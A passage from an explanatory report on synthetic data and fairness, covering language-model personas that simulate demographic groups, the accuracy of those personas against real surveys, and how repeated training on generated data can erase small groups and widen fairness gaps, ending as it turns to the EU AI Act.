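Second, knowing the distance from the ideal isn't enough to work out how to reduce it, because the same gap can have different causes. Fazelpour and Lipton give the example of arguing that institutions should ignore race now because a just society would. Ignoring race now would end programmes that address the effects of past discrimination. Women's lower incomes in 1994 could have come from unequal pay for the same work, exclusion from better-paid jobs, or a lack of childcare. Each cause needs a different remedy, but the parity penalty doesn't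 distinguish between them.

Third, ideal theory often assumes that nearly everyone does what justice requires, so it gives little guidance on how to act when many people don't. A lender that trains its model on data in which women and men have equal incomes acts as if employers already paid women fairly. If they don't, the lender may give a woman a loan she can't repay from her actual wages.

The second objection applies less to the causal generators, because their users have to specify how sex affects income before they remove any causal links. But the causal diagram covers only the variables in the dataset. It can show that sex affects working hours without showing the reasons, such as nursery fees or an employer's rules. It also doesn't show who could change those conditions, which matters especially when the disadvantage comes from many ordinary practices combined (structural injustice).

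Fazelpour and Lipton prefer a non-ideal approach, in which people start from an actual complaint, look for its causes, and ask who is responsible for dealing with them. Suppose women complain that a bank refuses them loans, and the bank finds that women repay as reliably as men who earn more. Income would then be a poor guide to repayment, and the bank could predict repayment directly, as the hospital could predict illness instead of cost. It could do this without raising anyone's income in the data.

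This approach still has room for ideals, as hypotheses about what would help that people revise when the results are bad. A bank that trained its model on data with equal incomes for men and women would have to follow its borrowers to see whether more women got loans they could afford or more fell into debt.

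## People simulated by language models

A developer who has no text from some group can ask a language model to write it. Developers usually give the model a persona, a description of an imaginary person, and tell it to answer as that person would. The description may be a single label, such as "a woman", or a page about the person's job, family and hobbies. Unlike swapping identity words in existing sentences, this method can produce essays, complaints, chat messages or survey answers where there were none. Developers use this text to train and test other models, and some companies sell simulated people as a replacement for interviews.

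Most of the evidence on whether personas resemble the people they describe comes from surveys, because researchers can put the same questions to both.

### Personas built from national statistics

A developer who makes up personas one by one will probably end up with too many of some kinds of people and none of others. Nemotron-Personas, a collection from the chip company NVIDIA with national versions, avoids this by drawing each persona's traits from official statistics. Kim and Cho (2026), in *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, describe the Korean version, which came out in April 2026 and contains about a million imaginary adults. They then tested whether these adults could stand in for the respondents to a national survey:

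1. **Drawing the traits.** A statistical model of how traits go together in the official figures picks a sex, age, education, occupation, region and type of household. If few women in their 70s have degrees, few of the personas for such women will have one.
2. **Writing the life.** A language model, Gemma 4, writes a background, hobbies and media habits to suit those traits.
3. **Choosing the panel.** Kim and Cho drew about 8,000 personas, with 200 to 600 in each of 14 groups defined by sex and age.
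4. **Asking the questions.** They gave each persona to a second language model, along with the survey's questions in Korean, and told the model to answer consistently as that person. They did this once with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and once with EXAONE, a Korean model from LG.
5. **Weighting the answers.** They counted each group's answers in proportion to its real share of the population.

A panel of 8,000 cost about $25 with Gemini.

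The official figures determine who is in the panel, so 67-year-old farmers make up about the same share of the personas as they do of the country. What such a farmer says about streaming video comes from the two language models rather than the figures. One model wrote the farmer's life, and the other answered the questions.

Even a generator that perfectly matches its mix of simulated people to population statistics reproduces the gaps in those statistics. The traits that Kim and Cho list, for example, do not include disability. *Issues in Measuring the Fairness of Social Representation in Synthetic (Speech) Data* points out that the US census undercounts some racial groups, and that government data can omit whole categories, such as non-binary people.

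### What the simulated Koreans got wrong

Kim and Cho compared the simulated panel with the 2024 Korea Media Panel Survey, whose interviewers visited 8,693 people at home. Eight of the questions asked whether people used services such as streaming video, messaging apps and generative AI. The simulated panel ranked the services in roughly the right order of popularity, but its usage rates were wrong by an average of 17.0 percentage points with Gemini and 13.8 with EXAONE. The survey's sampling error was under one percentage point.

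The results for separate groups are more relevant to a developer who wants to fill a gap. The table gives the average error for the 14 groups:

| Source of the estimate | Gemini | EXAONE |
|---|---|---|
| Persona with only a sex and an age | 22.3 points | 22.1 points |
| Full persona | 18.3 points | 15.1 points |
| The national average, used for every group | 11.6 points | 11.6 points |

The invented life stories helped, but assuming that all 14 groups behaved alike would still have been more accurate than using the panel. Gemini in particular associated digital services with the young, and underestimated streaming among people in their 60s by 64 points. Older Koreans are keen users of these services. In the 2025 survey, about 77% or more of every age band that answered the question watched short videos.

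Part of the error came from the survey calling short videos an "OTT service", a term that Koreans associate with subscriptions such as Netflix. When Kim and Cho removed the term and named YouTube Shorts, Instagram Reels and TikTok instead, the share of Gemini's personas who said they watched short videos rose from 32% to 77%. Shuffling the questions also raised the share, by 27 points. Real respondents may be sensitive to wording too, but the study did not test them. Even so, a developer who treats the panel's answers as facts about older people could mostly be measuring the effect of the survey's wording.

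These questions concern fast-changing habits in one country. Kim and Cho note that an earlier study of American political opinions found a much closer match. They suggest this is because models were trained on more text about those opinions, which also change more slowly. If they are right, personas will work worst for the groups and topics with the least training text, where developers are most likely to want them.

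### Text about a group and text by its members

A language model's training text rarely records who wrote it. The phrase "a blind person" appears mostly in text about blind people, which may well have been written by someone sighted. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) argues that a model told to answer as a blind person may therefore produce what sighted people imagine a blind person would say.

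The researchers recruited 3,200 people for a study covering 16 American identities. Some participants answered open questions as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers then collected 100 answers per identity and question from each of four models, including GPT-4. They used six measures of similarity to test whether the models' answers were closer to the members' answers or to the outsiders' imitations, which gave 24 comparisons for each question.

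When asked what it is like to belong to the group in American society, the models gave answers significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers in 18 of 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for white people. Wang and colleagues suggest that white people seldom mention their own race, so text that mentions it often comes from others. On two political questions, the models' answers were closer to the imitations in 27 of 48 comparisons for people with impaired vision and 32 for non-binary people, but only 15 for white people. GPT-4's answer about immigration, given as a person with impaired vision, included "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border".

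On more constrained tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive, the personas made little difference and the researchers found no such pattern.

They also found that the models flattened groups, meaning answers varied less within a group than real members' answers did. This held for all four models and nearly every identity and measure. For example, the non-binary personas often complained that others ignored their pronouns. Among the real respondents, one described using both "he" and "they", and another wrote about who "qualifies" as non-binary.

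The flattening is more likely to come from the later training that makes chatbots helpful and inoffensive than from the basic training objective. Wang and colleagues attribute it to the basic objective, which they say rewards a model for likely text, though they also suggest later training as a cause for the two GPT models. Their main explanation is doubtful because the objective also penalises a model for giving a rare answer too low a probability. A model that met the objective perfectly would give rare answers at their true rate in the training text. The tests date from the summer of 2023, so the exact figures are old, but a newer model can have the same problem if its developers trained it in a similar way.

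The team tried two remedies. Giving the persona a name common among Black Americans, such as Darnell Pierre, usually brought the answers closer to those of real Black men and women than the label "Black man" or "Black woman" did. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, led to gibberish before the answers became as varied as people's. A developer who only wants a wide range of answers may not need identity labels. For every model, descriptions that left out race, gender, age and disability, including one that mentioned a cat called George, gave at least as wide a range.

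### Differences that vanish and differences that grow

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about what happens to the differences between groups, which is a separate issue from flattening within a group. In both studies, the simulated people matched the overall answer.

Rachel Banawa of the Nielsen Norman Group, a firm that studies how people use software, carried out one of these studies. According to Pipeline Mag's *Synthetic Users Match the Headline and Get the Segments Wrong* (2026), an AI-written article about both studies, Banawa asked 604 professionals and 120 simulated ones about job terminology. Terms containing "UX", for user experience, were the most popular in both groups. But 93% of the simulated product managers used such a term, compared with 44% of the real ones. Overall, 84% of the simulated professionals and about 70% of the real ones did, so real product managers were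 well below their group's average and simulated ones slightly above theirs. The simulated panel also produced about a dozen different labels, compared with more than 50 from the real professionals, though a panel a fifth of the size would have produced fewer anyway.

In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four models the traits of real respondents to two large surveys, one American and one covering 63 countries, and asked the models to predict the answers. They then measured how much of the variation in the answers each trait explained, from 0% if the trait is no help in predicting the answer to 100% if it fully determines it. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the models' answers. Chen and colleagues call the simulated population a caricature. For one of the larger models, Claude Sonnet 4.6,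 the typical gap between groups was 2.3 times the real one in the American survey and 2.5 times in the international one.

Pipeline Mag suggests that models may flatten differences between jobs and exaggerate those between identities. A simpler explanation is also possible, because one tendency can produce both errors. Suppose a model gives every persona the most common answer in its group:

| | Real "yes", group A | Real "yes", group B | Real gap | Simulated gap |
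|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same most common answer | 80% | 60% | 20 points | 0 points |
| Different most common answers | 55% | 45% | 10 points | 100 points |

In the first row, everyone says yes, so a real difference between the groups disappears. In the second, everyone in A says yes and everyone in B says no, so a small difference becomes total. Chen and colleagues encouraged this by asking the models to predict one person's answer, since the best prediction is usually the most common answer among similar people. That can't be the only cause, because the models also exaggerated differences when asked for the probability of each answer.

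The figures for the gaps are probably somewhat too high. Chen and colleagues calculated the real gaps from the full surveys but the simulated ones from about 100 respondents per question, or about 14 in each of seven political groups. With so few people, even a perfectly faithful simulation could easily show a 20-point gap between the highest and lowest groups by chance. But chance could not make political views explain 67% of the answers, so the caricature is real for at least some questions.

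*Cultural Divergence Preservation* (2026) compared differences between countries in real and simulated surveys, and found that whether the simulation overstated or understated them depended on how the personas were built. With personas it calls "Cultural", the simulated countries differed more than the real ones. A developer therefore can't correct a panel by assuming that it always errs in the same direction.

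### Essays that helped without resembling their authors

An inaccurate persona can still be useful for training, because augmentation only has to reduce the trained model's mistakes. The American testing organisation ETS tried this with software that marks school essays. Badola, Zhang and Li (2026), in *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-generated Texts*, started with 10,875 real essays, of which 47% were by white students and about 4% each by Asian students and by a mixed category called "Others". They showed GPT-4 and GPT-4o five essays that had the same mark and came from students of the same group. The models had to guess the group and then write new essays in the same style. The researchers gave these new essays the same mark as the five examples.

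The models guessed the right group for about a third of the essays, when picking at random among the five groups would be right a fifth of the time. GPT-4 leaned towards "Asian" and GPT-4o towards "White", largely regardless of who had written the examples. Badola and colleagues separated the new essays by whether the guess was right, left out those meant to resemble white students' work, and trained a marking program on each set together with the real essays. They tested all the programs on 2,000 other real essays. Overmarking is the difference between the program's average mark and the human one, in standard deviations, and agreement with human markers is 1 when perfect:

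| Essays added | Overmarking, all students | Gap in overmarking between groups | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.826 |
| GPT-4, right guess | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.826 |
| GPT-4, wrong guess | −0.01 | 0.04 | 0.829 |
| GPT-4o, right guess | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.825 |
| GPT-4o, wrong guess | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.833 |

The gap between the groups stayed the same or grew slightly after the essays were added, although Badola and colleagues conclude that the essays reduced bias. The program had been marking everybody too generously by similar amounts, and this general error shrank. Its marks moved much closer to the human ones, even for white students, although no essays in their style had been added.

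The best agreement came from essays for which GPT-4o had guessed the wrong group. This set was more than twice as large as the one with right guesses, which may be why it did better. Either way, the benefit is very unlikely to have come from accurately imitating how Asian or Black students write. It may plausibly have come from the spread of marks. The researchers requested every mark from 1 to 6 equally often, so the synthetic data had many more very good and very bad essays than the real data. If so, a developer could get the same benefit without mentioning race.

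### How developers check simulated text

Kapania, Ballard and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline*, interviewed 19 people who build generative AI systems and 10 experts on responsible AI, all from organisations in the United States. Some builders used personas, hoping for more varied and natural text. Many said the text did not depict smaller populations accurately. One had asked for prompts reflecting different social and cultural identities, but all the responses were about tacos because every request had accidentally included the same example mentioning Mexican food.

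The builder caught that error by reading the output, and this "eyeballing" was the most common check. Reading can catch a mistake about tacos, but it is much less likely to reveal that members of a simulated group agree with each other too often, since each answer may look fine alone. Another builder measured diversity by counting the outputs that were not duplicates, but a thousand rewordings of one stereotype would pass that test. Several described pressure to generate first and check later. The experts warned about stereotyping, and one was wary of any synthetic test data, because test cases that depict minorities badly can make a system look safe for those minorities. Interviews with 29 people can't show how common these practices are, but they explain how a caricature could go unnoticed.

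Published research has similar habits. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, who found that papers on synthetic text rarely start from the needs of particular users, describe the result as "cultural scarcity", a term they take from the writer Jérôme Tharaud for the systematic absence of cultural diversity, context and alternative perspectives. They trace it to two other practices as well:

- Researchers build new datasets from old datasets and models without considering what these were for or what biases they contain.
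- They ask people to judge the finished text, but with no shared standard for what to judge or who is qualified to do it.

These practices can reinforce each other. For instance, a team might translate questions from an English dataset into Swahili and have fluent speakers check the grammar, but not whether people in Mombasa would ask those questions. Another team might then reuse the dataset because humans approved it. The review examined how researchers described their methods and did not measure the datasets themselves, so it gives reasons to expect cultural scarcity in the data but does not show how severe it is.

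### What to compare with real respondents

A useful validation puts the same questions, in the same words, to real members of each group that the personas represent. Matching the overall answer is not enough, as both of the 2026 studies of group differences found. The comparison has to include:

- **Each group's answers**, set against those of the same group in real life.
- **The differences between groups**, in size and direction.
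- **The variety within each group**, including rare answers and smaller groups inside it, such as older non-binary people.
- **A simple alternative**, such as the national average or a table of what people with the same traits usually say.
- **The effect of rewording**, to see whether the answers survive a change of phrase or order.

Differences between groups need their own measure because ordinary accuracy scores can miss them. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* took real answers from many countries and blended them step by step towards uniformity. At a setting of 40%, only about a third of the original difference between countries remained. Yet by a standard measure, the distance between the blended answers and the real ones was under 2% of what is typical for language models.

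Simple methods can predict people's answers as well as language models do, or better. For individual Americans, the best of the four language models that Chen and colleagues tested was right 58.9% of the time, the same as a table of the usual answers by demographic group, and a basic statistical model reached 62.2%. In the international survey, the table was right about 39% of the time and no language model exceeded 28%. Stanford's *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?* reports that real people give kinds of responses that language models almost never produce, so a simulator can score better on a synthetic benchmark without becoming any more like real people.

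Personas intended for training must also pass the test for augmentation, on real records from the group.

Personas may no longer be very useful once a developer has enough real answers. Kim and Cho used some of the survey's real responses to correct the panel's errors and tested the corrected panel on the rest. With about 80 real responses, the corrected panel was off by 9.3 points with Gemini and 8.5 with EXAONE, compared with 10.7 for a statistical estimate made from the same responses without personas. That advantage disappeared somewhere between 250 and 860 real responses, depending on the model. With 2,598, averaging the real answers in each group gave an error of 3.6 points, compared with 4.9 and 4.4 for the corrected panels.

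They also tested a case much closer to that of a missing group, withholding every real answer from one of the 14 groups and correcting the panel with answers from the other 13. The panel's estimates for the missing group were off by 6.2 points with Gemini and 5.7 with EXAONE, compared with 8.6 for a statistical model that used only the other groups' real answers. This is the best result for personas in the study, but it is partly due to the teenagers, an awkward group because every teenage persona was 19. With teenagers excluded, the panel still beat the statistical model when it used EXAONE, but not when it used Gemini.

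### Speaking for people who could speak

Some critics object even to accurate simulated voices. Their argument draws on what the philosopher Miranda Fricker called epistemic injustice in 2007, which means wronging people in their capacity as knowers. This can happen when a listener believes a witness less because of a stereotype about the witness's group, or when a society lacks the concepts people need to make sense of their experiences because nobody like them helped form its concepts.

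*Can LLM-generated synthetic data be representative?* distinguishes representation in data from representation by data. A developer who adds more surnames to the training set of a program that finds names in text is representing people in the data, while one who generates the opinions of Muslim women is using data to represent the women themselves. Fricker's unfair listener lets a stereotype outweigh what the speaker says. A persona prompt goes further, because the model generates the testimony from a group label and no speaker is there to contradict it. The simulated opinion is also fixed at one moment, while real people change their minds.

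The paper also considers the opposite hope, that accurate simulated responses might show the views of people whom earlier surveys ignored. It argues that checking their accuracy would require collecting real responses, which could then be used instead. Kim and Cho's results mostly support this argument, though they suggest that personas may still be useful when only a few dozen real answers exist.

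Wang and colleagues connect the problem to the history of disability research, in which sighted people wore blindfolds to simulate blindness. They also mention autism, where carers and relatives have often spoken for autistic people and asked for medical treatment, while many autistic people wanted accommodation and less stigma. A persona based mainly on relatives' writing would again substitute their views for those of autistic people.

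How serious the wrong is depends on what the simulation replaces. If a city asks simulated blind residents about a new crossing and builds it based on their answers, real blind residents lose their say, even if the simulation predicted their answers correctly. They also lose the chance to raise something the city didn't ask about, such as a problem with the bus stop. If the city uses simulated residents only to find confusing questions before it surveys real ones, nobody loses their say. Wang and colleagues draw a similar line between replacing participants and supplementing them.

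A group's members can also help make the data. They could write the examples that a generator imitates, choose the topics and reject outputs that seem false, much as Whitney and Norman suggested for faces. *Issues in Measuring the Fairness of Social Representation in Synthetic (Speech) Data* argues that groups should also set their own criteria for fair representation. One group might want the data to centre on its most vulnerable members, which neither equal numbers nor population shares would achieve. Another might reject synthetic data altogether because it expects the data to misrepresent its members or to improve a system used to monitor them.

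Including members of a group does not settle who speaks for it. A review panel of five people can make a group seem more uniform than it is, as a model does, and a veto by some members also applies to others who wanted the product to work for them. A developer can reduce the first problem by recruiting members who disagree with each other and keeping their disagreements in the data. For the second, the purpose of the data matters. The same recordings could be used to improve a speech recogniser that fails on a group's accent or to build a program that identifies the group's members by their voices, and people may reasonably agree to one use and refuse the other.

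## Training again and again on generated data

Generated records do not always stay with the developer who made them. They can end up on web pages and in public datasets, where other developers collect them to train new models. Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, mention image searches for baby peacocks, in which unrealistic generated pictures crowd out photographs of real chicks. They use the term model-induced distribution shift for a change that a model causes in the data from which later models learn. It can happen in several ways:

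- **Generated records join the training set.** If this happens over and over, the data lose their rare cases, and eventually the outputs all look much alike. Researchers call this model collapse.
- **Predictions become labels or outcomes.** A hiring model's rejections, for example, become the next model's examples of unsuitable candidates. Wyllie and colleagues compare this with American maps from the 1930s that marked down neighbourhoods with Black and Jewish residents. Banks probably used the maps to decide where to lend, which limited Black home ownership.
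- **People leave.** If a speech recogniser keeps failing on an accent, speakers with that accent may stop using it, and the next training set will contain even less of their speech.

### How a small group disappears

A small group can vanish even if every generator learns the shares in its training data exactly. Suppose five of a dataset's 10,000 records describe members of one group. A generator trained on this dataset produces 10,000 new records, a second generator is trained on those, and so on. Each round is a random draw, so the group may get seven records in one round and three in the next. As with the small countries in the census data, a group of five is unlikely to vanish in a single round. But if a round produces only two records of the group, the next generator has only two to learn from, and if a round produces none, later generators can't bring the group back because they have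 no examples of it.

The chance of loss is easy to calculate for a small group in a large dataset. Let qₜ be the chance that a single record has no "descendants" after t rounds. Then q₀ = 0 and, to a close approximation, qₜ = e^(qₜ₋₁ − 1). A group that starts with k records has vanished after t rounds with probability (qₜ)ᵏ:

| Records at the start | Lost after 1 round | After 5 | After 10 | After 20 |
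|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% | 91% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 21% | 42% | 63% |
| 20 | 0% | 0.2% | 3% | 16% |

The average number of records does not change. If many developers started with five records each, 63% of the developers would have none left after 20 rounds, and the rest would have about 14 on average. A large group is much safer. One that started with 2,000 of the 10,000 records would usually still make up between 16% and 24% of the total after 20 rounds.

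Real generators also make systematic errors. A model that is too simple for its data smooths away unusual cases, and the next model learns from the smoothed data. Small groups can therefore disappear faster than the table shows.

### Forty generations of digits and faces

Wyllie and colleagues tested this on four sets of images. For each set, they trained an image generator, a classifier that labels images, and a program that recognises which group an image belongs to. They then built two kinds of chain. In the classifier chain, the original generator supplied all the images, and each new classifier learned from the previous classifier's labels. In the generator chain, each new generator also learned only from the previous generator's images.

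| Dataset | What the classifier predicts | Groups | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ColoredMNIST | Whether a handwritten digit is below 5 | Red and green digits, half each | 40 |
| ColoredSVHN | The same for photographed house numbers | Red and green, 54% green | 40 |
| CelebA | Whether a celebrity is labelled "attractive" | Women (58%) and men | 5 to 10 |
| FairFace | A person's gender | Seven races and two age bands | 5 to 10 |

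One class in each dataset counted as the favourable outcome. The datasets were initially unbiased mainly in the size of each group, although according to the paper's summary, harm arose even in initially unbiased datasets. Half the handwritten digits were red and half were green, but 70% of the green ones had the favourable label, compared with 30% of the red ones. FairFace was closer to unbiased at the start because its collectors balanced it by race and gender.

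In the classifier chain, accuracy on the two sets of digits fell by 10% to 15% over 40 rounds. On the house numbers, two measures of unfairness rose by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1: the difference in how often each colour got the favourable label, and the equalised odds difference, which is the larger of the gaps between groups in true positive and false positive rates. On FairFace, accuracy fell from 57% to no better than guessing within 10 rounds. On CelebA, accuracy was close to guessing from the start because the first generator had produced far too many "unattractive" faces.

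The generator chain did more damage. Its images stopped being useful for training after about 15 rounds with handwritten digits, five with house numbers, and one to five with faces. On CelebA, accuracy fell by 15% and the smaller group's share of the generated images fell to zero.

In the CelebA experiment, men disappeared, and they had the "attractive" label less often. The experiment shows that a chain of generators can erase two-fifths of a population, but it does not show that the erased group will be one that datasets usually underrepresent. It is hard to predict which images will remain. The handwritten digits all came to resemble an 8, which happened to fall in the favourable class, and both colours remained. For FairFace, Wyllie and colleagues say in one place that the groups stayed balanced and in another that few non-white faces remained. Neither statement is very reliable, because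 the program that recognised race was right about 80% of the time for white faces and only about 45% for the others.

The generators were variational autoencoders, an older and simpler kind of model, and in the main experiments every training image came from the previous model. Wyllie and colleagues describe this as a worst case. The speed of the decline is therefore weak evidence of how fast modern image generators would decline, though the mechanism may well be the same.

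The most useful result for developers is that unfairness can grow without showing up in tests. Someone who didn't know about the chain might test each classifier against labels from the previous one, and by that test the classifiers in the first chain were almost 100% accurate and almost perfectly fair. For the handwritten digits, the equalised odds difference between successive classifiers stayed below 0.06 on average, while the difference measured on the original data grew to more than 0.2.

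As with the census data, a low unfairness score sometimes came from a useless classifier. In one version of the generator chain, the original labelling program supplied the labels in every round. Accuracy for the digits ended 10 to 20 points lower than when successive classifiers supplied them. Unfairness was also lower, because the classifiers eventually gave every digit the favourable label.

### Choosing who is in each batch

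Models usually learn from a few dozen or a few hundred records at a time, called a batch. Wyllie and colleagues tried to counteract the shift by controlling who was in each batch, using a method they call STAR. It works like this:

1. Draw a pool of images somewhat larger than the batch. The extra images are the "reparation budget", which was a quarter of the batch for most of the datasets.
2. Label every image in the pool with its group and class.
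3. Fill equal quotas for each combination of group and class, as far as the pool allows.
4. Fill any remaining places at random from the rest of the pool.

With CelebA's original mix, a pool of 125 contains about 15 men labelled "attractive". Their quota in a batch of 100 is 25, so all 15 are included and the group is still ten short. The random filling then adds mostly women labelled "attractive", who were already the largest category. The share of "attractive" men rises only from 12% in the pool to 15% in the batch, but this correction can build up over the rounds because each model is trained on a slightly more balanced set than it otherwise would have been.

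In the classifier chain, STAR clearly reduced both measures of unfairness on three of the four datasets, although accuracy fell on the house numbers. It did not help on FairFace because the first generator produced too few non-white faces for the program to choose from, which is the usual limit on bootstrapped augmentation.

In the generator chain, choosing the batches for the generators kept the groups and classes better balanced on all four datasets than choosing them for the classifiers did. But on the house numbers dataset, the classifiers' predictions became less fair. Wyllie and colleagues note that if the program keeps selecting images from a small group, those images may go through more rounds of copying and relabelling than other people's, and so pick up more errors.

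### What sampling leaves out of reparation

STAR stands for "stratified algorithmic reparation". The idea of algorithmic reparation comes from Davis, Williams and Yang, in *Algorithmic Reparation* (2021). They think research on fair machine learning wrongly assumes that society is a meritocracy with some errors in it. They give the example of a recruitment tool that Amazon began developing in 2014 and eventually retired. The tool was not supposed to consider applicants' sex, but it had learned from ten years of the company's mostly male hiring, and it marked applicants down for attending a women's college.

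*Algorithmic Reparation* proposes that systems should direct resources to people who have been denied them by institutions, especially those disadvantaged in several ways at once. The aim is equity, which means giving according to need instead of treating everyone the same. Reparation also means asking whether a system should exist. For predictive policing, Wyllie and colleagues suggest that it might involve giving less weight to records produced by over-policing, requiring stronger evidence before the model flags somebody, or removing the system.

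Sampling can represent one part of this, deliberately giving some people more weight than their share of the data because the data are suspect. It also fits the idea that repair has to continue, since STAR acts in every round.

Reparation traditionally means that wrongdoers make amends, both materially and symbolically, to the people they wronged. Setting quotas for a training batch does not compensate anyone or acknowledge a wrong. Red digits have no history of mistreatment, and men whom annotators found unattractive are not an obvious case for redress. Equal quotas are also an odd target, because Davis and colleagues reject equal treatment as a substitute for equity. Wyllie and colleagues concede much of this. They used equal quotas because they had no real case to work from, and they do not claim to have achieved justice.

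The word "reparation" is also disputed. Courts usually require an identifiable offender and victim, and some theorists, including Iris Marion Young, have doubted that reparation suits structural injustice. Davis and colleagues accept that the legal model fits badly but think it should change, because so much harm has no single culprit. Two of them have since developed the proposal into a book, *The Injustice of Fairness* (Davis and Williams, 2026).

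### Biographies that became less fair

Language models can go through the same process with text. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, repeatedly trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on professional biographies. They started with 27,752 real ones, with equal numbers from each of 28 professions, and then replaced them with generated ones in two ways:

- **Seeded:** the model receives the first 30 tokens (words or parts of words) of a real biography and writes the rest. About half of the resulting text is generated.
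- **Few-shot:** the model sees three real biographies from a profession and writes a whole new one.

They also varied which model they trained. In both the iterative and recursive conditions, the latest model wrote the biographies. Each iterative training run started again from the same earlier model, whereas each recursive run continued training the latest model, so its errors could build up.

After each round, the models read real biographies and chose between the person's profession and a related one, such as nurse and physician. The fairness gap here is the difference between men and women in how often the model chose correctly, combined over all the professions. (It is a root mean square, which gives large gaps extra weight.) The team also tracked scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. After the first training on real biographies, the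 gap was 13.2 points and the MMLU score 42.1%:

| Further training data | Gap after 1 round | Gap after 4 rounds | MMLU after 1 round | MMLU after 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real biographies | 12.6 | 12.6 | 40.3% | 36.3% to 34.6% |
| Seeded, iterative | 17.5 | 18.3 | 42.2% | 39.3% |
| Few-shot, iterative | 16.4 | 19.7 | 41.5% | 39.4% |
| Seeded, recursive | 15.8 | 20.4 | 42.0% | 33.8% |
| Few-shot, recursive | 16.4 | 13.9 | 40.6% | 26.9% |

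(For real biographies, the last column gives the scores after three and four further rounds.)

Proskurina and colleagues call the growing gap "fairness collapse". After one round, the gap rose by about three to four points under every synthetic condition. MMLU scores fell by less than two points and accuracy at choosing professions hardly changed, so someone checking only the usual quality scores would have noticed little wrong.

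The comparison with real biographies is the strongest evidence. Further training on real biographies also lowered MMLU scores, probably because a small model trained only on biographies loses other knowledge, but it did not widen the gap. The gap was above its starting point in all 20 measurements after synthetic training and below it in all four after further training on real text. Its exact size is less certain, since under one condition it fell by three points in one round and rose by four in the next.

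Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell from 16.1 to 10.6 over five rounds of seeded recursive training. This is weak evidence that the model did not degrade, because the team measured perplexity on each round's own training text, and generated text can be easier to predict than real text.

Existing stereotypes mostly grew stronger. The model initially recognised female nurses 9 percentage points more often than male nurses. After five rounds of seeded recursive training, the gap was 43 points. For professors, men's advantage rose from 22 to 31 points. On a separate test of stereotyped sentences, however, the model's preference for the stereotype ended slightly lower than it began.

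In the few-shot recursive condition, the gap peaked at 18.8 points after two rounds and then shrank to 13.5 after five. This apparent recovery came as the model was failing more generally. After five rounds, its MMLU score was 24.6%, no better than guessing, and it chose the right profession 72% of the time, down from 80%.

The seeded results also show that keeping a group's numbers steady is not enough. Every seeded biography starts with the opening of a real one, which often reveals the person's sex, so women are unlikely to have dropped out of the data. But the model's descriptions of people changed. For example, one real dietitian had studied food in Italy, taught Pilates and started an online business. By the fifth round, the model continued the same opening with a generic clinical career and stray web-page text. The experiment covers one small model, one language and two recorded genders,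 so larger models may behave differently.

### Keeping real data in every round

Fresh real records can bring back a group that has vanished. In the earlier example, a group with five records in 10,000 had a 42% chance of being missing after ten rounds. If a tenth of each round's data is new records from the real population, the chance falls to about 12%. If half is, the chance falls to about 1%, and a group that does go missing is likely to return in the next round.

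Experiments also suggest that keeping real data in the training set helps prevent collapse. When Wyllie and colleagues made half of the classifiers' training data real, accuracy on the handwritten digits stayed between 92% and 93% through all 40 rounds. Proskurina and colleagues cite earlier studies in which keeping enough human-written data prevented or reduced collapse. The amount needed varies and, according to the research summarised in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), depends partly on how good the first model was and how the size of the training set changes.

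Real images are not enough if their labels are generated. In another test on the digits, every generator learned only from real images, but accuracy still fell because each classifier learned from the previous classifier's labels. The real records also have to keep including the group. Wyllie and colleagues simulated people leaving by choosing the real half of the data to match the previous classifier's predictions. There, applying STAR to the classifiers worked much better than applying it to the generators, because fairer predictions kept the real half balanced too.

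Filtering out bad synthetic records can speed up model collapse. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, studied organisations such as hospitals that cannot pool their data and so judge synthetic records against their own incomplete files. Their filters keep records that resemble the local ones and discard those that are rare locally but matter elsewhere. Chameleon and MedEqualizer, the gap-filling programs for portraits and patient records, reject records that fall outside the region of the existing data, so using them repeatedly could carry the same risk. Qiao and colleagues reduced the loss of diversity by building a shared reference from several organisations' data without exchanging the raw records.

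Developers should track each group's share of the training data, but that share can hold steady while some kinds of examples within the group become rarer. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) retrained a generator of clothing images for six rounds. A classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The researchers had altered some generated images between rounds, which led the classifier to label other items as bags and made the typical bags less typical. For data about people, developers can check for a similar problem by comparing generated members of a group with real ones, including both common and unusual cases.

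The developer should also measure errors for each group in every round, using real records that people have labelled and that never enter training. Proskurina and colleagues' results suggest doing this from the first round, before general quality scores change. The developer should compare each model's errors with those of the original model as well as its predecessor. If each model's fairness gap is allowed to be two points wider than its predecessor's, the gap could grow by 20 points in ten rounds.

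## The EU AI Act: synthetic data before sensitive data

To measure a model's errors for each group, a developer has to know who belongs to which group. In the European Union, organisations often can't lawfully use that information. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits them, with few exceptions, from processing "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnicity, religion, disability and sexual orientation. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, lets developers use such data to find and correct bias, but only if synthetic or other data can't do the job effectively. (Sex and age are not special categories, so comparing men with women doesn't require this permission.)

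### What Article 10 requires

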